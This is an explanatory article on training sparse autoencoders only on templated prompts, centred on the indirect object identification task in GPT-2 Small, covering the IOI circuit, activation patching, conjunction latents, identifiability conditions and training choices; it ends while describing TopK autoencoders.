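# Sparse autoencoders trained only on templated task prompts

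## Background: templated tasks, causal variables and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the vectors that the model computes between reading its input and producing its output. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called its dictionary, and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one thing a person can name.

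The activations normally come from a large body of general text, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, includes the large corpus in its definition of the training objective. The method doesn't require this, though. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) trained some sparse autoencoders on activations from a single kind of sentence, in which little changed except the names, places and objects, and others on activations from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The first kind is a task dictionary and the second a web-text dictionary. It is still fairly unclear whether the narrow data help or hurt, and most of the direct evidence comes from one small model and one sentence pattern.

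### One sentence, three attributes

The sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Three labelled properties, or attributes, describe the names in any such prompt:

- IO, the indirect object: the name that occurs once, here Mary.
- S, the subject: the name that occurs twice, here John.
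- Pos, the position: whether the IO name or the S name comes first. Here it is IO, a pattern that Makelov and colleagues label ABB. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" has the same IO and S but the other order, BAB.

A template is a sentence like this with slots in place of the names, the place and the object. Filling the slots at random from lists gives thousands of prompts, and because a program chooses the fillers, every attribute of every prompt is known without hand labelling. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task with 15 templates. Makelov and colleagues used three, so that the names would always appear in the same positions, and filled them from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places. They trained on two of the templates and half of the words, and tested on the third template and the other half.

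Both groups studied GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the model outputs a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The standard measure of success on IOI is the logit difference at the last token of the prompt:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

This equals the difference between the two names' log-probabilities, because the shared normalising term cancels. On the test prompts of Makelov and colleagues the average is about 3.3, which makes Mary roughly 27 times as probable as John. The IO name has a higher logit than the S name on about 99% of prompts, but accuracy is only about 91%, because a third token can have a higher logit than either name. The logit difference is also more sensitive than accuracy, because it changes when a component slightly favours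 Mary on every prompt, even if the model's top answer never changes.

These figures depend on the set of prompts as much as on the model. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports 3.73 with a pool of 16 names. For accuracy, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92%, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. All four used GPT-2 Small, so the differences presumably come from the templates, the word lists and the scoring.

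### How GPT-2 Small finds the name

IOI is attractive as a test bed because Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of the mechanism. They traced it through the model's attention heads, which move information between token positions. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer. Each head reads from the residual stream, a running sum kept at every token position, and adds its output to that sum. The group of heads responsible for a behaviour is called a circuit, and the IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

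The computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads obtain the same information in two steps. Previous-token heads first copy "John" onto the token after its first occurrence, and the induction heads then match the second "John" to that copy.

The S-inhibition heads come next. At the final token, "to", they attend to the second "John" and bring forward two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of its first occurrence. Both signals lower the attention that the next heads, the name movers, pay to John. The name movers also operate at the final token, where they copy whichever earlier name they attend to into the output. Because they attend less to John, they mostly copy Mary.

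Of the two inhibition signals, the position of the repeated name matters much more at this stage of the circuit than which name it was. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the position information was altered, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while leaving its position alone produced less than 8% of that drop. A dictionary for these heads that consisted mostly of latents for individual names would therefore miss the main causal variable, even if the latents looked easy to interpret.

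When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the copying. A small effect from removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component did nothing. Their account is also incomplete. The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

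The mechanism can also fail on sentences that differ only slightly from the template. If an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference fell to 1.23 on such passages and that the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time. An extra mention of John in the same place did not hurt performance.

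### Prompts about one entity

In a second family of templated prompts, the correct completion is a fact about a named thing. The best-known set is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which has templates for different attributes of a city. For example, "Paris is in the continent of" should be completed with "Europe", and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Another template is for the country. *RAVEL* also includes prompts from Wikipedia that mention a city without testing any of its attributes, such as "Tokyo is a large city". The full set covers 3,552 cities, with six attributes and 150 templates, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

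The aim is to find the part of an activation that holds one attribute and no others. Replacing the continent part of a Paris prompt's activation with that from a Tokyo prompt should change the continent from Europe to Asia and leave the language French. The RAVEL score is higher when both happen. The task is harder because the attributes do not vary freely. An IOI template can put any name in either role and in either order, whereas Paris always has the same continent, country and language.

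### Activation patching and causal variables

The swap just described is a case of activation patching, which supplies most of the causal evidence in this area. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. For IOI it might go like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The source prompt has Mary as the indirect object, and the destination prompt is identical except that Alice takes her place.
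2. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation of interest, say the output of one name mover head at the final token.
3. Run the model on the destination prompt, but overwrite that same activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the logits. If "Mary" has gained on "Alice", the activation carried information about the indirect object, and later parts of the model used it.

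The direction of the swap affects what the experiment can show. Patching from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, as with the backup name movers, corrupting one may change little even though patching in either one would restore the behaviour.

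Patching results also depend on how the two prompts differ. In a prompt with the names "John and Mary … John", Mary is the indirect object and comes second. Changing the names to "John and Mary … Mary" alters both who the indirect object is and where it stands, while changing them to "Mary and John … Mary" alters only who it is. Patching will therefore pick up components that track position only with the first change. It cannot detect whatever the two prompts share, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results give no information about behaviour outside the prompts used. Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, has a similar limitation because it removes only what varies across the set.

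Patching can test whether an attribute is a causal variable or only a label. Mueller and colleagues start from a causal model, which is a simple hypothesised algorithm with named variables. A causal model for IOI might have a variable for the position of the repeated name and a rule that the output is the name in the other position. The algorithm predicts how flipping that variable should change the answer. The experimenter uses patching to flip the corresponding part of the network's activation and checks whether the network's answer changes in the same way. If it does so reliably, the variable faithfully summarises what that part of the network contributes and counts as a causal variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that scored entries on this principle. Entrants submitted a location in the model and a way of splitting its activations into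 concepts. The organisers then intervened on one concept and measured whether the model's behaviour changed as expected.

An attribute can fail this test even when it is easy to read off the activations. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a feature that people can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses. An attribute can also be causal at one location in the network but not at another. Makelov and colleagues expected from the circuit that editing the IO name in the name movers' outputs would change the answer directly, and that editing it in the S-inhibition heads' outputs would have no effect.

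### The sparse autoencoder

Let $a$ be an activation with $n$ numbers in it, for instance the output of one attention head at the final token. The autoencoder has $m$ hidden units, or latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. In the basic version that Makelov and colleagues describe, the encoder computes how strongly each latent is active:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

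Here $f$ is the list of $m$ latent activations, $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $m \times n$ matrix of learned weights, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned vectors of length $m$ and $n$. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j u_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

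The reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is the fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus each latent's direction $u_j$ multiplied by its activation $f_j$. The directions $u_j$ are the columns of the $n \times m$ matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, over $N$ example activations $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(N)}$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big( \big\|a^{(k)} - \hat{a}^{(k)}\big\|_2^2 + \lambda \big\|f^{(k)}\big\|_1 \Big)$$

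The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the latent activations and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, a number that the researcher sets. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The average number of latents active on one activation is called L0. Each direction $u_j$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty for free by making the directions longer and the activations $f_j$ smaller. (Later variants, called gated and TopK, enforce sparsity in other ways.)

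Ideally, an IOI prompt would activate three latents, one for IO = Mary, one for S = John and one for the order of the names, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ would supply what all the prompts have in common. Makelov and colleagues compute a supervised dictionary of this form from the known labels and use it as a benchmark. The SAE loss is computed from activations alone, without labels for names, roles or answers, so other sets of directions can also achieve a low loss if they reconstruct the activations accurately and sparsely.

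The choice of text affects training only through the $N$ examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained a dictionary on about 7 million activations of Pythia-410M, another small language model, using text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. They tested it on IOI sentences by patching in latents from a sentence with a different indirect object. They needed to patch fewer latents than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. So a dictionary trained on general text can contain directions that matter for a specific task. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare their dictionary with one trained on IOI prompts.

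### Matching a latent to an attribute

Latents come without labels, and someone has to work out what each one responds to. With templated prompts there is a simple way to do it, which is to compare the prompts where the latent is active with the prompts where an attribute has a given value. Precision is the share of the latent's active prompts that have the value. Recall is the share of prompts with the value on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines the two:

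$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 50 prompts out of 1,000 have IO = Mary, and a latent is active on 60 prompts, including 45 of those 50. Precision is 45/60 = 0.75, recall is 45/50 = 0.90, and F1 is about 0.82. Makelov and colleagues mostly treat an F1 score above 0.8 as a clear match, which means precision and recall are both at least 0.67.

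Middling F1 scores are harder to interpret. If half of all prompts have the order ABB, a latent that is active on every prompt has precision 0.5 and recall 1 for that order, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it carries no information about order. A latent that is active exactly when Mary is the indirect object and comes first detects that combination perfectly. But if Mary comes first in half of the prompts where she is the indirect object, the latent has precision 1 and recall 0.5 for IO = Mary, so its F1 is also 0.67. Another weakness, which Makelov and colleagues point out, is that F1 ignores how strongly a latent is active. A latent that is weakly active on every prompt and strongly active for Mary can score badly despite being informative.

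A high F1 score shows only a correlation on the prompts tested, which is a real limitation when the prompts are templated. In every standard IOI prompt, the indirect object is both the only name that occurs once and the correct answer. A latent with an F1 of 1 for IO = Mary might respond to Mary receiving something, to Mary being the unrepeated name, or to "Mary" being the word the model is about to output. Testing more prompts from the same template would not distinguish these possibilities.

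A dictionary trained on web text has to divide its latents among everything that occurs there, and sentences like the task prompts are a tiny part of it. A dictionary trained only on task prompts can devote all its latents to the task, so it is more likely to give IO, S and Pos their own directions. But it can learn only from the differences the template varies, and its latents may fit those differences closely without matching any variable that GPT-2 Small uses in other text.

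## What a fixed template allows a dictionary to learn

Makelov and colleagues approximate the activation of an IOI prompt at a given location in GPT-2 Small by a sum with one vector for each of the attributes IO, S and Pos. For a prompt with indirect object $x$, subject $y$ and order $z$,

$$a \approx \mu + \text{io}_x + \text{s}_y + \text{pos}_z$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over all IOI prompts. The vector $\text{io}_{\text{Mary}}$ is the average over the prompts where Mary is the indirect object, minus $\mu$, and the other vectors come from the same calculation. Plain averages are good enough because the three attributes vary independently. If the attributes were correlated, the average for Mary would also include the effects of whatever else is common in Mary's prompts. Makelov and colleagues recommend a least-squares fit for that case. If the activation holds no linear information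 about an attribute, that attribute's vectors shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

The sum works like a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction with $\mu$ as the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, except that each vector is either absent or present at full strength.

Some natural-looking sets of attributes do not work. Makelov and colleagues tried the first, second and third name in the sentence, and the resulting sum approximated the model's behaviour poorly. A little algebra shows that such a sum cannot represent order at all. Take the prompts with names "Mary, John, John" and "John, Mary, John", which have the same IO and S but opposite orders. The third name cancels when we subtract one sum from the other, which leaves

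$$n_1(\text{Mary}) - n_1(\text{John}) + n_2(\text{John}) - n_2(\text{Mary})$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the vectors for the first and second name. This difference should equal $\text{pos}_{\text{ABB}} - \text{pos}_{\text{BAB}}$ for every pair of names. But exchanging Mary and John reverses its sign, so it can only be the same for every pair if it is zero.

### What never varies, and what varies together

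If every activation in the training set contains the same vector $c$, the decoder bias can supply $c$ without a sparsity penalty, while a latent for it would add $\lambda\|c\|$ to the loss on every prompt. Training therefore puts whatever the templates hold constant into $b_{\text{dec}}$, and no latent needs to represent it.

Makelov and colleagues used two training templates, which both begin "Then, [name] and [name] had" and end in "to". One is about saying something and the other about giving an object, so a latent could distinguish them. But because a name occurs twice in every prompt, training doesn't favor a latent for "a name has been repeated", although detecting the repetition is the first step of the IOI circuit. A task dictionary can only learn which name was repeated and where it stood. In web text some names recur and others don't, so a web-text dictionary could have a latent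 for the repetition itself.

A dictionary also can't separate two properties that always vary together. Counting tokens from zero, the first name in these templates is always token 2 and the second is always token 4. Suppose GPT-2 Small has one vector $g$ for "the indirect object is the first name" and another, $h$, for "the indirect object is at token 2". Every ABB prompt contains both and every BAB prompt contains neither, so only the sum $g + h$ ever appears. Adding any vector to $g$ and subtracting it from $h$ gives exactly the same activations. A single latent for $g + h$ reconstructs them, and more prompts from the same templates could not show which of the two properties it represents.

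Labels do not help here, because if an experimenter gave the supervised dictionary both properties as attributes, each average would contain all of $g + h$ and the reconstruction would count it twice. A template in which the names start at another token does help, and Makelov and colleagues report that their results also hold with shifted templates. Prompts about cities have the same problem, but no change of template can separate the attributes of a given city.

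### The price of separate latents

A dictionary can also merge attributes that do vary separately, because merging them can lower the sparsity penalty. As an idealised case, suppose the io, s and pos parts of every activation are at right angles to one another and have length 1, and the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly. Decoder directions have length 1, so a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it contributes, and the L1 penalty for a prompt is the sum of those lengths.

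With separate latents for the three attributes, each prompt activates three latents at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 3. The dictionary needs 434 latents in total, with 216 for IO names, 216 for S names and 2 for the orders.

At the other extreme, each latent represents one full combination, such as Mary as IO, John as S and order ABB. Its direction is the sum of the unit vectors for the three parts, divided by $\sqrt{3}$ because the vectors are perpendicular and their sum has that length. Only one latent is active per prompt, and the sparsity penalty is only about 1.73. But the dictionary needs a latent for every combination, which makes 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 latents, since the IO and S names must differ.

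Latents that fire only for a combination of attribute values are conjunction latents, and some kinds require fewer latents than others. A dictionary could pair S with Pos, with one latent for "John is the subject and the order is ABB" and another for John with BAB, and represent IO separately. It could also pair each name with the order, so that each of the two active latents contributes a name vector plus half of the order vector. Each contribution then has length $\sqrt{1 + \tfrac14}$, and the sparsity penalty for the two is $\sqrt{5}$.

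| Dictionary | Latents needed | Latents active | L1 cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO, S and Pos separate | 434 | 3 | 3 |
| IO separate, S paired with Pos | 648 | 2 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |
| IO and S each paired with Pos | 864 | 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| One latent per combination | 92,880 | 1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

The ranking of merged and separate latents doesn't depend on the right angles, which only simplify the arithmetic. The length of a sum of vectors is less than the sum of their lengths unless they all point the same way, in which case the two are equal. Replacing two latents that are active together with one latent for their sum therefore almost always lowers the L1 penalty. When one attribute is weak, merging can remove most of its contribution to the penalty. If the order vector had length 0.2, the penalty would be 1.2 with separate latents for S and Pos and about 1.02 with a pair latent.

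Training doesn't give exact reconstructions, because the penalty shrinks the activations. Suppose a latent should contribute a vector of length $c$, and its direction is at right angles to those of the other active latents. Its best activation is then $c - \lambda/2$, which gives a loss of $\lambda c - \lambda^2/4$. Summed over the active latents, this loss is still lower for the S-Pos and full-combination dictionaries than for separate latents at every $\lambda$ below 2. At $\lambda = 2$, the best activation for the separate latents is zero.

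The encoder must also be able to recognise a pair, and a single ReLU unit can do it. To detect John as subject with order ABB, let the unit's weights be proportional to $\text{s}_{\text{John}} + \text{pos}_{\text{ABB}}$. If the two orders are equally common, the order vectors are exact opposites, because they must average to zero. Assume also that the vectors of different names barely overlap. The dot product of $\text{s}_{\text{John}} + \text{pos}_{\text{ABB}}$ with the centred activation is then:

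- 2 if John is the subject and the order is ABB
- about 1 if someone else is the subject and the order is ABB
- 0 if John is the subject and the order is BAB
- about −1 if neither condition holds

A threshold of 1.5 leaves only the first case active. Multiplying the weights by $2\sqrt{2}$ and setting the encoder bias to $-3\sqrt{2}$ gives an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ in that case, which is exactly the value required for the reconstruction.

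So the L1 penalty favours conjunction latents, but the size of the dictionary limits how many it can learn. The main task dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues trained had 1,024 latents. Covering all the combinations would take about 90 times as many, but 1,024 is plenty for the S-Pos pairs, or for both names paired with the order. Pairing IO with S would take 46,442 latents, so of the three possible pairings only the two with order fit. The result is much the same if training uses only half the names, 108, because the four dictionaries in the table then need 218, 324, 432 and 23,112 latents.

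The dictionary's width does even less to prevent latents for whole combinations where an activation holds only two of the attributes. Makelov and colleagues found S and Pos together at many points of the circuit, and all three attributes together in the queries of one name mover head. (A query is the vector that a head compares with earlier tokens to determine where to attend.) If only S and Pos are present, 432 pair latents cover every combination, so a dictionary with 1,024 latents could have one for each kind of activation it is trained on, with a sparsity penalty of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2.

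A conjunction latent would not by itself show that GPT-2 Small represents "John, mentioned second" as a unit. Makelov and colleagues fitted a supervised dictionary with separate vectors for every (IO, Pos) and (S, Pos) pair, using least squares and no L1 penalty. Its reconstructions were close to those of the simple three-part sum, which explained between 91% and 100% of their variance when averaged over each class of heads and type of activation. The contributions of names and order are therefore mostly additive in this model, so the L1 penalty alone could be responsible for S-Pos latents.

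### How far the idealisation can be trusted

Attention head activations in GPT-2 Small have 64 dimensions, so 434 directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Two random directions in that space have a cosine similarity of about 1/8 in magnitude, so each active latent slightly disturbs the inputs of the others. The parts also differ in length, and places, objects and templates add variation that the three attributes don't describe.

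Even with a single simple attribute and unlimited data, noise can give the ideal dictionary a higher loss than a messy one. Makelov and colleagues showed this in a toy model with two equally common clusters of points in 100 dimensions. The clusters have unit noise in every dimension and are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a vector of length 2. A person would describe the data with two latents, one per cluster, but a dictionary of 1,000 latents, with directions drawn at random from a scaled copy of the same data, had a lower total loss than this two-latent dictionary across the values of $\lambda$ they examined. The toy model is an extreme case, because noise contributes 100 of the expected squared length of 104.

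The most important assumption is probably that every part has a fixed strength. A conjunction latent has a single direction, so it can only reproduce its parts in one ratio. If the order signal were sometimes half as strong and sometimes twice as strong, regardless of the name, an S-Pos latent would usually reconstruct it wrongly, while separate latents could scale independently.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed something similar with simpler data. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss could keep falling slightly as they added dozens of latents, with each latent active on a shorter arc. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the gains stopped early, at roughly two latents per dimension. Their theoretical model excludes conjunctions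 by assuming that each latent belongs to a single feature, so the result is an analogy and not a direct confirmation. Still, a template that switches attributes fully on or off lacks the kind of variation that stopped latents from splitting the circle further.

### Other dictionaries for the same activations

Makelov and colleagues describe several dictionaries that could plausibly represent IOI activations, to show that a dictionary may be useful without matching the supervised one. They compare the dictionaries by how easily an experimenter could edit one attribute in the model's activations, such as changing the IO name from Mary to Alice.

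The dictionary with separate attributes is the easiest to edit. The experimenter subtracts $\text{io}_{\text{Mary}}$, adds $\text{io}_{\text{Alice}}$ and leaves everything else alone.

A dictionary could also represent each name as a large gender vector plus a small correction for that name. Changing the order still takes one replacement, and changing a name takes at most two. F1 scores would easily identify the per-name latents, but cosine similarity could miss them because most of $\text{io}_{\text{Mary}}$ would lie along the gender direction. Makelov and colleagues tried this arrangement as a supervised dictionary and found no additional benefit.

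In a third dictionary, each latent stands for a small set of names, and the sets overlap. One latent might be active for Mary and Alice and another for Mary and Ruth, so only Mary activates both. Changing a name means replacing several latents, though the subject and the order can stay as they are. No single latent looks like a latent for Mary. If the names are equally common, a latent shared by two of them has an F1 of 0.67 for each, below the usual threshold of 0.8. Makelov and colleagues judged that their autoencoders resembled this arrangement more than the others, whether trained on IOI prompts or on web text.

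The worst case in their list is the dictionary with one latent per combination. Every edit replaces the entire reconstruction, so the experimenter might as well patch in the whole activation from another prompt. A latent for a combination with Mary as the indirect object has perfect precision for that property, but it is active on only one in 430 such prompts, so its F1 is below 0.005.

The dictionaries that pair names with order fall in between. With S-Pos pairs, the experimenter can still change any one attribute by replacing one latent, for instance "John, ABB" with "John, BAB". But the replacement depends on the current subject, so no single latent can be added to set the order to BAB. If both names are paired with the order, changing the order takes two replacements.

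Counting replacements is therefore a poor test of whether a dictionary separates the attributes. One replacement can change the order whether the dictionary uses separate latents, S-Pos pairs or full combinations. In the idealised case, however, that replacement removes a third of the reconstruction with separate latents, two thirds with S-Pos pairs and all of it with full combinations. Makelov and colleagues measure the share removed as well as the success of the edit.

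### Conditions for recovering a unique dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, up to trivial changes such as reordering the latents. Idealised IOI activations do not determine a dictionary, since all four in the table reconstruct them perfectly. Known mathematical conditions guarantee identifiability, and comparing templated data with them shows where the ambiguity comes from. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when one is violated the guarantee is lost, but training may still succeed.

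*Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, summarises the classical theory as two conditions, one on the directions and one on how strongly they are active. The first is that if at most $k$ directions are active at once, any $2k$ of them must be linearly independent. For IOI $k$ is 3, and six name vectors in 64 dimensions can easily satisfy this. The two order vectors can't, because they are opposites. A simple remedy is to let $b_{\text{dec}}$ include the BAB vector and use one latent for the difference between the orders. If the orders are equally common, this doesn't change the average L1 penalty. The second condition is that the coefficients must be diverse enough to span the full range of possibilities, which is harder for a template to meet than the first.

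Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a more recent version for autoencoders. They prove that two of them, trained independently on the same distribution, will have nearly the same dictionary and the same latent activations if the reconstruction error is low and three further conditions hold:

1. The combinations of active latents must be rich enough. For every latent there must be two examples that share only that latent, and for any two latents there must be examples that contain one each and have nothing in common.
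2. The activation strengths must vary continuously for each combination, instead of taking a few fixed values.
3. The directions active in any two examples, taken together, must be close to perpendicular.

IOI templates meet the first condition. Two prompts can share Mary as the indirect object but differ in subject and order, and similar examples exist for every other case. Prompts about cities would fail it if the model had separate latents for Paris's continent and language, because the two would always occur together. The S-Pos dictionary also meets the first condition, so the condition does not distinguish between the candidates. The idealised model's on/off strengths violate the second condition. If order has two latents, the third condition also fails, because their opposite vectors cancel.

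Training on web text doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary either. Nelson and colleagues repeatedly trained TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ most active latents, on Pythia-160M's activations on text from the Pile. Matched latents in different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on the same input overlapped by only 40%. Allowing negative activations, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions, raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%.

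Fixed strengths alone may not prevent a dictionary from learning the true features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that their training method, which controls how often each latent is active, recovers all the true features under certain conditions. They also tested it on synthetic data much like the IOI model, using an autoencoder with 2,048 latents. The data had 256 features in 48 dimensions, and each example contained exactly three features with equal, constant strengths. The method recovered the features as long as no two occurred together too often, and recovery dropped sharply when the measure of co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

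This simulation differs from IOI in how often features occur together. With three features picked at random out of 256, a given pair appears in about one example in 11,000, so a latent for that pair would hardly ever be useful. In IOI prompts, half of John's appearances as the subject are in the order ABB. The theorem of Chen and colleagues also requires features to be about equally common, whereas each order occurs in half of all prompts and each IO name in one out of 216. According to their analysis, a latent tends to learn features that occur less often than its target frequency but more often than roughly the square of it. With the 1% target they used in this simulation, latents would tend to learn the names but not the order. The full version of their method avoids this problem in principle by giving groups of latents different targets.

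*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless these are so sparse that an example almost never contains more than one. An IOI activation can contain three, so sparsity helps less here than one might expect. The theory also assumes that features occur independently, which isn't true in a template because each slot is filled exactly once. This exclusivity has the advantage that the vectors for ABB and BAB can never cancel, since no prompt has both orders. Cancellation causes errors in an example from the paper, where two features with opposite directions are active at strengths 1.0 and 0.8 but the autoencoder recovers them as 0.2 and 0.

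Most of these difficulties involve the order of the names. Each of the two possible orders is far more common than any single name, both occur with every name, and a dictionary needs only a few hundred latents to pair each name with each order. A task dictionary is therefore most likely to blur name order, the attribute that the S-inhibition heads depend on most.

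## Training a dictionary on a few thousand prompts

Makelov and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each location in the IOI circuit, in two rounds. In the first, they used only the basic autoencoder with an L1 penalty. Those dictionaries reconstructed the activations well but worked poorly for changing the model's answer, so in the second round they added two newer variants, gated and TopK, and a more elaborate training schedule.

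### From prompts to a finished dictionary

A location is one kind of activation, from one attention head, at one token. Examples are an S-inhibition head's output at the final token "to" and a name mover's query at the same token. The duplicate-token and induction heads act at an earlier token, the second occurrence of the subject's name, so their dictionaries use outputs from there. Each of these activations is a vector of 64 numbers. Fixing the token narrows the training data further, because a web-text dictionary for an S-inhibition head must reconstruct the head's output at many different words, while the task dictionary is trained only on its output at "to".

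Makelov and colleagues then ran GPT-2 Small on 20,000 IOI prompts and saved the activations, with another 8,000 prompts for evaluation. If all 216 names are used, 20,000 prompts contain about 93 examples of each IO name and 46 of each combination of S name and order. Most full combinations of IO, S and Pos never occur, and those that do usually occur once. For a second task, they used only several thousand prompts for training and testing together. In these prompts, such as "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17", the starting year took one of 20 values, and the model should continue with a later year.

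The next step is normalisation. Heads differ in the size of their activations, so the same λ could be a heavy penalty at one location and a light one at another. The first round rescaled the activations at each location to an average length of 1, and the second to √64 = 8. This affects how to read the penalties. Making activations 8 times longer multiplies the squared error by 64 but the L1 term by only 8, so λ has to be 8 times larger for the same trade-off. The second round's penalties of 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 5.0 therefore correspond to roughly 0.06 to 0.6 on the first round's scale, where the values were 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. (This assumes that both rounds computed the loss in the same way.)

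The dictionaries had 1,024 latents, 16 times the dimension of the activations. In trial runs on the name movers' queries, width and λ made the most difference, and batch size affected only the speed of training.

The second round of training lasted 2,000 epochs, or passes over all the training prompts. At the first round's batch size of 1,024, that is about 20 updates per epoch and 40,000 in total. The learning rate was 0.0003 and fell steadily to zero over the last quarter of training.

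Some latents die during training, becoming inactive on every training example. ReLU then gives them a gradient of zero, so ordinary training can't revive them. Makelov and colleagues re-initialised dead latents every 500 epochs in the first round, and at epochs 501 and 1,001 in the second. The second round's method, taken from earlier work on web text, points the new latents towards examples that the dictionary reconstructs badly. With only 20,000 prompts, those examples may be a few unusual combinations of names, so the resets could encourage latents for particular prompts.

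Finally, someone has to choose which version to keep. The second round saved 14 checkpoints per run, eight of them in the first 128 epochs. In the first round, Makelov and colleagues chose λ and the checkpoint for each location by looking at two numbers on test prompts. One was L0. The other was the share of the logit difference that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{SAE}} - \Delta_{\text{mean}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{mean}}}$$

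Here $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal logit difference and $\Delta_{\text{mean}}$ is its value under mean ablation. Suppose the normal value is 3.3, mean ablation lowers it to 2.3, and the reconstruction gives 3.1. The recovered share is then 0.8. Almost all the chosen dictionaries recovered at least 0.8 with fewer than 25 active latents.

### L1, gated and TopK

An L1 penalty makes the active latents too weak, and much too weak at the higher settings. Suppose a second-round activation of length 8 were the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, for IO, S and Pos. Each part would have length 8/√3 ≈ 4.6, and the best activation for its latent would be 4.6 − λ/2. About 5% of each part would be lost at λ = 0.5, and more than half at λ = 5.0. Makelov and colleagues found that the highest penalty left about three or four latents active per prompt, close to the supervised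 dictionary's three, while the lowest left 20 to 30. An L1 dictionary can therefore have roughly the expected number of active latents or roughly the right strengths, but it's hard to get both.

A gated autoencoder makes the two decisions separately. It computes one number per latent to decide whether the latent is on, and another to decide how strongly:

$$f_j = \mathbf{1}[g_j > 0]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(r_j)$$

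For each latent, $g_j$ and $r_j$ are linear functions of the activation whose weights differ only by a scale factor. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $g_j$, so $r_j$ can take whatever value reconstructs the activation best. An on/off step has no useful gradient, so training includes an extra term that measures how well the positive parts of the $g_j$ alone reconstruct the activation. Since this term is paired with an L1 penalty, merging two latents that are active together should still lower the loss.

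A TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest values, needs no sparsity penalty:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Training minimises only the reconstruction error. Makelov and colleagues tried $k$ = 3, 6, 12 and 24. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as is standard, but left out an auxiliary loss that TopK autoencoders normally use to revive dead latents.

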